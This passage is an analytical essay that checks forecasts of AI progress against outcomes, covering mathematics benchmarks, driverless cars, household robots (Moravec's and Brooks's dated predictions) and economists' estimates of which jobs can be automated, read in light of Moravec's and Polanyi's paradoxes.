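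0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

One year without growth would cut the 2030 figure to 8.6%, close to what the other superforecasters predicted. The experts expected 7.3% in 2027, which requires the share to triple every year until then.

None of these driving forecasts can be scored before 2027. Even then, they will be hard to compare with the mathematical one, because the share of trips depends on adoption as well as ability, while a Millennium problem only has to be solved once. Mayland said his 2027 forecast was lower than the experts' because of regulation and manufacturing.

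Mayland also brought up Moravec's paradox unprompted. He warned himself that a problem he found extremely hard might be relatively easy for a machine, and tried to keep that bias out of his forecast. He gave a 40% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, about twice the median. Compared with the typical expert, he was more optimistic about mathematics and more pessimistic about driving, which is the correction the paradox implies. The biggest influence on his mathematics forecast, however, was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

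For the panel's best-known result, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress as the closest to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The first version of the report wrongly presented these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves. An expert who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario would have given the same answer, 30%, as one who was 99% sure of it. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake. In the discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an account of the mistake, one commenter added that even the slow scenario assumed contested claims about what household robots would do by 2030. Even if the answers were probabilities, they would be little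 use for comparing domains, because each scenario combines research, writing and physical work.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, the testing group METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Most of the progress the panel had expected by December happened in under three weeks.

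### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People do not always underestimate AI on formal tasks. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

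| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |

The forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and the one for fixing software was too high. The two largest underestimates were in cybersecurity and ordinary computer use. The FrontierMath result is a counterexample to the claim that AI always beats expectations on formal tasks. However, the forecasters had some help, because OpenAI's model o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and those who answered late already knew about the jump.

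Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, finished third in that survey. In January 2026 she made ten predictions in five categories, including the ones about research papers and Slay the Spire 2. Each category had an easier task, which she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one, which she gave about 20%. On August 13 she scored the predictions with the help of two AI models. She found that progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

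Cotra's easier mathematical task was to solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, the kind that AI models had failed to solve a year earlier. Several AI systems solved it in July and finished with perfect scores. The easier logistics task was to organize a birthday party for about twenty guests, including the invitations, the food and a cake. She thought that AI already had every ability this needed, but she could not find a clear case of it doing the whole job. AI was not close to doing the harder task, organizing a wedding with 100 guests, and she expected poor reliability and judgment to be the obstacle.

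A party is an open task that takes the kind of everyday competence Minsky thought people undervalue. But Cotra's forecast for the party still had four and a half months to run, so she had made no error on it yet, and the contrast with the Olympiad doesn't yet show the paradox at work. In a footnote, Planned Obsolescence adds that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

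### The shortage of physical questions

None of Cotra's ten tasks or the AI Digest's five benchmarks needs a robot. The four AI achievements scored in the 2022 tournament were all in mathematics, exam questions and reading. The expert panel defined general intelligence as doing better than most professionals at the non-physical parts of non-physical jobs. These exercises therefore support half of the forecast claim, that formal milestones come early, at least for forecasts made before people had seen each jump in ability. They include almost no physical milestones, so they cannot show that physical milestones come late, or even that they come less early than formal ones.

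Organizers could have included some. The University of Pennsylvania's Program on Vehicle and Mobility Innovation ran two tournaments on car technology with the company Good Judgment, in 2016 and 2017–18. The second covered self-driving cars, according to the program's report *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (2018). The expert panel has also surveyed its members about robotics, but those forecasts are about a year old at most, too recent to add much to the record.

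The most relevant of Metaculus's many questions about robots concern dates still in the future. In October 2025 its forecasters expected a robot that could build with LEGO as well as a kindergartner in March 2027 and a reliable household robot in August 2032. They expected a robot that could change a baby's diaper without help to be on sale to the general public in July 2041 (*When will there be a robot available for sale to the general public*, 2024). They also gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks*). Of the three forecasts with specific dates, the LEGO one will be the first useful test, though it will not be possible to tell before 2027 whether the robot has arrived later than expected.

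In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, disappointed by a robot sports event in China, published a set of household chores for robots to attempt, with medals for the first to succeed. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* explains that basic laundry folding happens to suit current methods, and that robots will need new techniques to be generally useful. Holson later described the list as partly a prediction of what robots could not yet do but would manage soon. Robots beat the challenge within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. One from Sunday, the company behind the laundry robot Memo, earned a bronze medal by rolling up matched pairs of socks. Holson's informal forecast had no dates or probabilities, so its error cannot be calculated.

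## Predictions about driverless cars and robots

Forecasting tournaments have included few questions about robots, but since the 1980s roboticists and car companies have been publishing predictions about them with dates attached, and many of those dates have passed. Moravec made some of the earliest predictions, so we can check whether knowing about the paradox made him a better forecaster.

### Moravec's household robots

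In *Mind Children*, the book with the best-known wording of the paradox, Moravec also expected "a general-purpose robot usable in the home" within ten years, or by 1998, according to a reader's review that quotes page 23. *Robots Around Us*, a 1995 magazine column by Hardenbergh, gives the book's predicted date as the millennium.

In his 1991 essay, Moravec expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to clean bathrooms, weed lawns, tune up cars and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He didn't expect them to be clever. If a robot banged its elbow while chopping beef for stroganoff, it would keep doing so until its owner found it another place to work or the manufacturer fixed the program.

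Moravec's forecasts became more specific in the late 1990s, when the computers in research robots were finally getting faster. He put a date in the titles of *Autonomous Free-Ranging Utility Robots for Mass Market before 2005* (Moravec, 1998) and a talk, *Mass Market Mobile Utility Robots by 2005* (Moravec, 1999). In December 1999, he wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that by 2010 robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. A later Scientific American reprint, which mentions driverless-car contests held in 2005 and 2007, still gives the 2010 date.

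Moravec was less consistent in 2000. In the slides for an October talk, *Robots*, he expected that by 2010 a vacuum cleaner would be able to map a home. In another version of *Robots*, he expected machines for "most simple chores" in 2020. Two months after the talk, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) again expected those machines "perhaps by 2010".

| Moravec's forecast | Forecast date | Outcome | Error in years |
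|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose home robot (1988) | 1998 | Unmet | At least +28 |
| Robot that cooks, weeds and cleans bathrooms (1991) | 2010 | Unmet | At least +16 |
| Mass-market mobile utility robots (1998) | 2005 | Robot vacuums from 2002 | −3, for floors only |
| Person-sized robot for simple chores (1999) | 2010 | Unmet | At least +16 |
| Vacuum cleaner that maps a home and empties itself (2000) | 2010 | Mapping about 2010, self-emptying 2018 | 0 or +8 |
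| Robot for most simple chores (2000) | 2020 | Unmet | At least +6 |

Moravec predicted single-purpose machines fairly well and general-purpose ones badly. Even if one of the laundry robots now being tested in homes were generously counted as general-purpose, his 1988 forecast would still be off by 28 years.

His method explains much of this. He estimated how much computing a task needed, then looked up when computers would be fast enough. In 1999 he redid his earlier estimate from the retina, this time scaling up by weight:

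10 million detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second for the retina

1 billion × 75,000 ≈ 100 trillion instructions a second for the brain

Moravec thought a billion instructions a second, roughly the power of a guppy's brain, would be enough to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar buildings. Laptops reached that speed in the early 2000s. By 2025 a graphics card costing about $2,000 could do around 100 trillion simple operations a second, so his hardware forecast held up well, but robots did not advance as he had predicted. He had allowed for this, writing that if he was wrong, people would find skills that robots still lacked even with a whole brain's worth of computing power. He had also assumed that the mechanical side was more or less solved, since factory arms were already adequate for manual work.

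In the same 1991 essay, Moravec predicted that reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" in 40 years, or by 2031. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 counts as superhuman reasoning, the error is −5 years, compared with at least +16 for the household robots. The −5 is only approximate, because the forecast's wording is vague and a mathematician guided much of the proof. But the two errors differ by more than twenty years, and the difference is consistent with the forecast claim. Moravec himself made the error that people now use his paradox to explain. He believed that moving took far more computation than reasoning, but still expected a robot cook two decades before a superhuman reasoner because he thought a simple robot could manage with a brain like a reptile's.

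Moravec's dates for robots as intelligent as people are harder to judge. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could provide the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take twenty years, with an effort equal to that of the weapons laboratories. Nobody funded either program. In his 1988 book, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he expected such robots to be common within fifty years, and in 1999 he gave a date of 2040. That date had moved by about two years, from 2038, while his date for a useful home robot slipped by twelve.

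### Driverless cars

Driving is a physical task that doesn't require hands. Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that a driving program controls only the steering, the engine and the brakes, while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints. If physical milestones come late mainly because hands are hard to build, driverless cars should have arrived roughly on time.

Driverless cars seemed close to ready in 1995, when Navlab V, a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States from Washington, D.C., to San Diego. According to Moravec, it drove itself more than 95% of the way using an ordinary laptop computer. No company sold the public rides with nobody at the wheel until 25 years later, and only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

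Car makers and technology companies made most of their well-known forecasts between 2012 and 2019.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google (2012): ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 | +3 |
| Nissan (2013): commercially viable self-driving cars | 2020 | At the end of 2025, cars on sale still needed a driver's supervision except in narrow conditions | At least +5 |
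| Ford (2016): ride-hailing cars in volume with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022; Amazon's Zoox carried passengers in a few such cars in 2025 | At least +4 |
| General Motors (2017): commercial driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise charged for driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022 | +3 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla (2019): a million robotaxis | 2020 | Unmet at the end of 2025 | At least +5 |

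Brooks keeps a longer list of twenty predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true, even late. The table uses a looser standard, counting rides in which a person elsewhere can help the car. Both collections consist of bold forecasts that people remember because they failed, so they probably exaggerate how wrong the typical engineer was. Still, every forecast in the table was too optimistic, even though these companies had much better information than the public.

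The size of the error in Brin's forecast depends on which event counts as fulfilling it. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of Google's cars. If that ride counts, the forecast came true two years early. If the forecast required a paid service that anyone could use, it came true three years late. If "ordinary people" means people in most large American cities, it still has not come true and is at least nine years late.

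Waymo's service remains small. Brooks cites an estimate from August 2025 that it had 1,836 cars, with 800 in San Francisco, 500 in Los Angeles, 400 in Phoenix, 100 in Austin and 36 in Atlanta. Its revenue was running at about $350 million a year. The company planned to add five more cities in 2026, and in the middle of that year Brooks expected it to do so, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. But Waymo had pulled back from freeways in May after several safety incidents. Zoox served small areas of two cities. Tesla's taxis in Austin still had an employee on board or in a car behind.

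Unusual situations cause many of the remaining problems. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm this first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. On another occasion, Brooks stood in the street to stop an empty Waymo from squeezing past a delivery truck with a long load hanging over its edge. The car tried to pass three times before it turned around, apparently after a person had intervened.

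A human driver would have understood the truck at a glance. The car could steer and brake but had difficulty interpreting the situation. This fits better with the idea that forecasters misjudge open tasks of every kind than with the idea that they misjudge physical ones.

Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to do things like close a door that a passenger left open. Brooks suspects that remote staff advise the cars every few miles, but the companies don't publish how often this happens. The frequency matters for forecasts of wide availability, because a taxi that needs a lot of help from people saves less money.

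### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, who had argued in the 1980s that reasoning must be easy compared with moving around, published a list of predictions on January 1, 2018. He has graded it every New Year since and plans to continue until 2050. In his notation, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to end in 2050 (Brooks, 2019). Some items have both a NET and a BY date.

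A NET date marks the start of the period in which Brooks thinks something could happen, so the prediction remains correct even if the event never happens. A NET date can therefore show that he was too pessimistic, but not that he was too optimistic. The reverse is true of a BY date. Brooks recognized this problem and considered using pale blue to mark events that still had not happened years after their NET dates.

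| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that go to any address in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | In San Francisco by 2024, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | About ten cities expected by the end of 2026 |
| A major city closes an area to human drivers | NET 2027, BY 2031 | No city has plans, except perhaps Singapore |
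| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | No demonstration |
| Laboratory robot that carries a package from a van into a house | NET 2025 | No demonstration |
| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Nothing reliable even for one task |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in products | 2025 | Disputed |
| The "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models, 2023 |

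One of Brooks's predictions is about a driverless taxi that goes to any address. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years before the date he predicted. He doesn't count it, because people help the cars remotely and because it sometimes drops him some way from his house. He said in January 2019, before these services existed, that a driverless car could have no human driver "even operating it remotely", so he didn't invent the condition afterwards. But Waymo's remote staff give advice and don't drive. He was willing to count services with remote help for his prediction about fifty cities, though he expected that prediction to be right either way.

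A passenger in San Francisco can summon an empty car and ride across the city in it. On that reading Brooks was too pessimistic by at least eight years about a physical task, even though the executives in the earlier table were too optimistic about the same technology. The errors have opposite signs because the forecasters expected such different dates. (His first scorecard also gives 2022 for a more restricted taxi service, where the later ones give 2021. Waymo's Phoenix service began before either date, if the suburbs count as part of a major city.)

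His robot predictions have held up better. He said in 2026 that, if anything, he had been too optimistic about them, especially about robots for elderly people. A robot that lifts someone out of bed has to be strong, but a strong walking robot is heavy enough to hurt people if it falls. Manufacturers have been making lighter robots, which can't support a person's weight. His prediction about home robots also sets a strict requirement, since the robot must cope with steps and clutter. Amazon's Astro and the best robot vacuums navigate a house well but can't climb a step.

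Brooks's grade for the conversational agent seems too harsh. When ChatGPT gained a voice in 2023, he thought it met half of the description because it didn't fall into obvious patterns, but it remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. In 2026 he still considered the memory requirement unmet and called his date too optimistic, although by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations. Brooks wants something closer to human memory, with a model that keeps updating itself, but the 2018 wording doesn't require that. The error is about 0 on the 2018 wording and at least +1 on his interpretation.

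He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key idea. It arrived in 2023, though he admits that he was lucky with the date and had "no idea it would be LLMs". His more ambitious predictions have no clear test. He expected an AI system "at the level of a mouse" no earlier than 2030, a robot as intelligent and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048, and a robot with "any real idea about its own existence" only after 2050. People who disagree about what language models understand will also disagree about whether the last prediction has come true.

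Brooks's list contains no predictions about proofs, programming or games. When a reader asked in 2019 why he had left out the video game StarCraft, he replied that game playing meant "diddly-squat" for the advancement of AI. Other forecasters made their largest errors on the tasks he left out, so we can't tell whether he would have done any better on them.

Brooks and Moravec agreed about what was hard for robots. Beside his 2018 prediction about home robots, Brooks wrote, "What is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots." But Moravec calculated his dates from the growth of computing power, while Brooks based his on four decades of watching how slowly laboratory work turned into products. That experience seems to have helped his predictions more than the paradox did, although it may have made him too cautious about Waymo.

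### General-purpose robots in 2026

Videos are poor evidence of what robots can do, and sales figures and long trials are better. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a room arranged to avoid anything difficult. Frequent camera cuts can hide failures and make a robot look faster.

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that companies shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024 and were projected to ship around 82,000 in 2026. Factories have about five million industrial robots, most of which repeat one job. Brooks reports that the head of one humanoid company has predicted its robots will be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes, or roughly 160 times the number of humanoids projected to ship worldwide in 2026.

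Robots have run longest in jobs where little unexpected can happen. A Sawyer robot from Brooks's former company, a single arm on a fixed stand, ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory before it stopped work in late 2025.

In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours of work. In jobs like these, similar objects arrive in much the same place all day.

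Published success rates for robots in homes are rare. The laundry robots are an exception, though none has been shown to work as fast as a person. Even 99% reliability may not be enough. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that reliable would still make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements, which might only cost money in a factory but could kill someone in a hospital.

Newman lists what robots still lack. Recent results weaken some of his points more than others, and his case about hands is the most convincing. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands bend in as many as 27 ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But nobody has combined this flexibility and sensitivity with human strength and durability, and the sensors wear out under heavy use.

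But many jobs don't need a hand like that. Brooks, who is generally skeptical, says suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles than any robot with fingers. The laundry results partly address Newman's point about floppy materials. Suction and folding won't help a robot tighten a bolt in a cramped space, another of Newman's examples.

Newman is less convincing about planning and context, such as knowing where a household keeps its supplies or how its owners like their meals. He says that language models are making great progress in reasoning and common sense, and Rachman and colleagues say general-purpose models show "astonishing ability" to run robots. Cooking a meal or plumbing a bathroom would be a much harder test, because the robot would have to change its plan when a bolt stuck or a child ran in. Newman also cites the shortage of training data for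 robots.

Humanoid robots' balance has improved more than skeptics expected. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoids needed human help to get up after a fall. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, the roboticist Joydeep Biswas said that the newer robots at RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition that had 55 humanoid teams in 2026, fell less and no longer needed people following them around. The running record in Beijing also suggests that balance has improved. But Biswas also said that humanoids were rarely the best choice for practical work. A robot on wheels can pick up and move a block more easily, because it doesn't have to keep its balance while it reaches.

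Roboticists' own forecasts have become more optimistic. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2026 that in 2023 he would have said robots would probably not be part of daily life in his lifetime. In 2024 his answer was "maybe 10 years", or about 2034, and by 2026 it was five to ten years, or 2031–2036. Almost all of the change came between 2023 and 2024.

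## Predictions about which jobs would be automated

Economists have forecast job automation with much the same reasoning that roboticists applied to machines, but their forecasts are harder to evaluate. An occupation combines many tasks, so automating half of them may not eliminate the job. Employers also decide whether to automate, and costs, laws and customers affect that decision. A forecast can therefore be right about the technology and wrong about employment, or the reverse. Few of these forecasts include dates, so the error in most of them cannot be measured in years.

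### Skills that nobody can state as rules

Many economists start from an idea related to Moravec's paradox, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that we know more than we can tell. The MIT economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) and applied it to automation.

He argued that a programmer has to understand every step of a task before writing a program to do it. Programmers automated multiplication and company payrolls long ago because the steps are known. But people can't explain how they break an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognize a species of bird from a glimpse, write a persuasive paragraph or think of a hypothesis. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. By this argument, programmers can't automate work that depends on tacit knowledge, so the people who do it are safe.

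Autor preferred Polanyi's paradox to Moravec's because it also explains why reasoning was easy for computers. People invented arithmetic and logic as explicit procedures, whereas movement, speech and common sense evolved without anyone writing down how they work.

The two paradoxes disagree about professional work. If abstract thought is easy for machines, as Moravec believed, a financial analyst is in more danger than a cleaner. If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, both are fairly safe, and the clerk who follows a procedure is the one at risk. Employment before 2014 fitted Polanyi's version better. Sales, office, production and laboring jobs fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012, while the shares of better-paid professional jobs and worse-paid service jobs grew. (Autor thought that trade and other changes had contributed too.)

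### Pinker's gardeners and the left turn

Pinker's 1994 forecast followed Moravec. He expected intelligent machines to threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, and thought gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure in their jobs for decades.

Thirty-two years later, Pinker has been right about gardeners and cooks, since no robot can do all of either job. The evidence is weaker for receptionists. Software can now answer calls and book appointments, but employers have had mixed results with it, including the Australian bank that reversed its call center cuts. Language models can do much of an analyst's reading, calculating and writing, yet banks still employ analysts. This doesn't prove Pinker wrong, because he didn't say when the threatened jobs would go.

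Parole decisions show why software may not be adopted for a task it can do. Software has long been able to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending, but people still decide whether to grant parole. In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) argues that some digital tasks need a particular person to be accountable for the outcome, even when the computation is trivial. Li expects this requirement to protect such work from automation however good the models become. The requirement explains slow adoption well but is less convincing as a basis for prediction, because a legislature can change who is accountable for a decision.

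In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane chose driving as an example of work that computers could not take over. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involved so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes this passage and points out that Google announced its self-driving Priuses only six years later.

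Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody would discover the rules for driving. Engineers instead gave the car detailed maps and trained its software on examples, so it could drive without anyone explaining how. Driverless taxis were still rare in 2024, however, and most people who drove for a living in 2004 were in no danger of losing their jobs to them over the next twenty years.

### Autor's forecast

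Autor knew about both ways around Polanyi's paradox. One, which he called environmental control, is to simplify the surroundings until a machine can work in them. In warehouses using the Kiva system, for example, robots carry whole shelves across a flat floor to human workers, who handle all the individual goods. Autor thought Google's car worked similarly and compared it to "a train running on invisible tracks".

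The other way was machine learning, in which a program infers the rules from examples. Autor was doubtful about how far this would go. A program trained on pictures of chairs might learn what chairs look like without learning that people sit on them, so it might mistake a traffic cone for a seat. He found the learning systems of 2014 uncannily accurate at times but usually only so-so. He also reported that computer scientists disagreed about their long-term potential.

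David Autor underestimated machine learning, at least for work done on a screen. Of his four examples of tacit skill, language models can now write a persuasive paragraph, and phone apps can identify many birds from a photo. Success at developing a hypothesis is harder to judge because a hypothesis's value depends on later experiments. People are still needed to break eggs in an arbitrary kitchen. Since all four skills are tacit, Polanyi's paradox does not explain why machines learned writing before cooking.

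His predictions about employment have held up better. He expected middle-skill jobs that combine technical knowledge with flexibility, such as electrician, plumber and medical technician, to last for decades. Electricians and plumbers are still in demand, though only twelve years have passed since his prediction. He also stressed that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. An excavator replaces a lot of digging by hand, but it makes its operator far more productive.

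Autor also expected technology to keep raising the demand for skilled workers, including people with analytical and writing skills. Language models have made that prediction much less certain.

### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne were more confident about machine learning. They argued that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks:

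- perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room
- creative intelligence, the ability to produce ideas or objects that are both new and valuable
- social intelligence, as used in negotiation, persuasion and care

To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine learning researchers labeled 70 occupations as either fully automatable (1) or not (0). They described each occupation by nine ratings from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned how the ratings related to the labels and gave each of 702 occupations a score, f, which they converted to a probability:

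P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero means a 50% probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of US workers, which is the source of the well-known claim that 47% of jobs were at risk.

Frey and Osborne tested their model by training it on half of the labeled jobs and predicting the rest. Given one job labeled automatable and one labeled not, it rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. The model could therefore reproduce the researchers' opinions, but those opinions could still be wrong about the future.

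Frey and Osborne treated their probabilities of automation as a rough timeline. They expected transport, office support and factory jobs to be automated first. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, and jobs that needed creative or social intelligence would be automated last. Physical work would be automated before creative work, the opposite of what Moravec's paradox suggests. They gave petroleum engineers a 16% chance of automation and financial analysts 23%, but restaurant cooks and receptionists 65% or higher. This nearly reverses Steven Pinker's prediction that machines would threaten stock analysts and petrochemical engineers before cooks and receptionists.

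| Occupation | Probability given in 2013 | What machines could do by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | Write competent essays and articles, but no bestselling novel yet |
| Software developers (applications) | 4.2% | Write and repair much ordinary software |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Prove famous conjectures, sometimes with human guidance |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | Make images and layouts from a description |
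| Electricians | 15% | Not wire a house |
| Plumbers | 35% | Not plumb a bathroom |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | Translate many languages as well as a fluent amateur or better |

These are probabilities that a whole occupation could be automated, so a machine that writes essays doesn't refute the 3.8% for writers. The ranking of occupations is easier to test. Frey and Osborne estimated that plumbers were nine times as likely as writers to be automatable, but machines can now do far more of a writer's work than of a plumber's. The researchers had labeled plumbing as not automatable, but the model still gave it 35%, presumably because plumbers' ratings for creativity and social skill were low.

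Frey and Osborne's prediction that physical tasks would be hard to automate has held up much better than their prediction about creative ones. They doubted that engineers would fully solve perception and manipulation within a decade or two, and robots in homes still have trouble with clutter and unfamiliar objects. *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* predicted that automated workers would appear in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes or offices, which fits where robots have been most useful.

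"The Future of Employment" (2013) treated creative work as safe from automation because people can't state their creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. This is Polanyi's argument again, and it failed for the same reason as the argument about left turns. Language and image models learned from examples what people like. The need for social skills also protects jobs less than it did. In 2013 chatbots could not pass for people even in typed conversation. They now converse fluently, but work such as caring for a patient also requires a body.

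Frey and Osborne's 47% figure is often mistaken for a forecast of unemployment. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and their horizon was "perhaps a decade or two", or roughly 2023 to 2033. More people were employed in the United States in 2025 than in 2013, which is evidence against a forecast of mass unemployment but little evidence about what machines could do.

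### Exposure to language models

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, economists began to estimate which jobs were exposed to language models. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 tasks from O\*NET. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had some exposed tasks and that 19% had at least half of their tasks exposed. The jobs at risk were now in office work, writing and programming, while manual trades were among the least exposed.

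Workers in exposed jobs won't necessarily be replaced, since a worker who finishes a report in half the time may write more reports. The exposure estimates also have no dates, but they do seem to predict where people use AI. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in which actual use and estimated exposure had a correlation above 0.7.

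Schaal describes three other studies about employment. Freelancers in the most affected occupations on the website Upwork received 2% fewer orders and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release. By 2025, employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to other workers, mainly where AI replaced tasks instead of helping with them. Firms that adopted AI cut their early-career hiring by 22%, starting in 2023.

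These figures are consistent with employers having begun to use language models in place of some junior staff. However, the declines are relative, and it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affected hiring in those years. Senior workers in the same occupations did better, possibly because they have more tacit knowledge from experience. If so, Polanyi's paradox may still protect some workers within an occupation, though no longer the occupation as a whole.

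### An index built on the paradox

Most estimates of jobs' exposure to AI depend on what AI can do at the time. Schaal based his index on Moravec's paradox and related ideas so that it would not go out of date with each new model. He had three language models score O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors, with 2 always meaning easiest to automate.

| Factor | A task scores 2 if | A task scores 0 if |
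|---|---|---|
| Variation in human performance | Trained workers differ greatly, as in designing trading strategies | They perform alike, as in drawing blood |
| Data abundance | Many digital examples exist, as in debugging software | Few exist, as in adjusting machines by feel |
| Tacit knowledge | A beginner can do it, as in data entry | It takes years of experience |
| Algorithmic gap | The brain has little advantage, as in writing technical documentation | The brain has a large one, as in repairing plumbing |

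Variation in people's ability at a skill serves as a proxy for Moravec's paradox, on the idea that evolution has made everyone good at old skills such as moving, while people still differ widely at recent ones such as mathematics.

A task's score is the average of the four. If debugging software got 2, 2, 1 and 2, it would score (2 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.75. A plumbing repair with 1, 1, 1 and 0 would score 0.75. Schaal then averaged the scores for each occupation, counting its core tasks twice.

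Management, science and technical jobs were the most exposed groups on the index, and maintenance, farming and construction were the least. Graphic designers were near the top, and power-line installers near the bottom. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found low-paid ones most at risk. The index correlates at 0.72 with the scores from Eloundou and colleagues and negatively with those from Frey and Osborne.

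The scoring instructions partly produce this apparent support for Moravec's paradox. They require the models to give a low score for the algorithmic gap to tasks that need "significant physical manipulation", and a low score for data to tasks that people mainly demonstrate physically. Because physical work is marked down twice, the index will rank it as hard to automate whether or not it is.

The instructions for scoring tacit knowledge are mostly about how much training and seniority a task takes, which isn't what Polanyi meant by the term. Breaking an egg takes little training, so it would score 2, as if it needed almost no tacit knowledge, even though people can do it without being able to explain how. This factor also runs in the opposite direction to the other three, so averaging them partly cancels it out.

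Schaal acknowledges other weaknesses. No human checked the scores, one of the three models scored only about 60% of the tasks, and the examples in the instructions may have influenced the answers. The weights also didn't have to be equal. The agreement with Eloundou and colleagues shows that language models gave similar ratings under two sets of instructions, not that the ratings predict outcomes.

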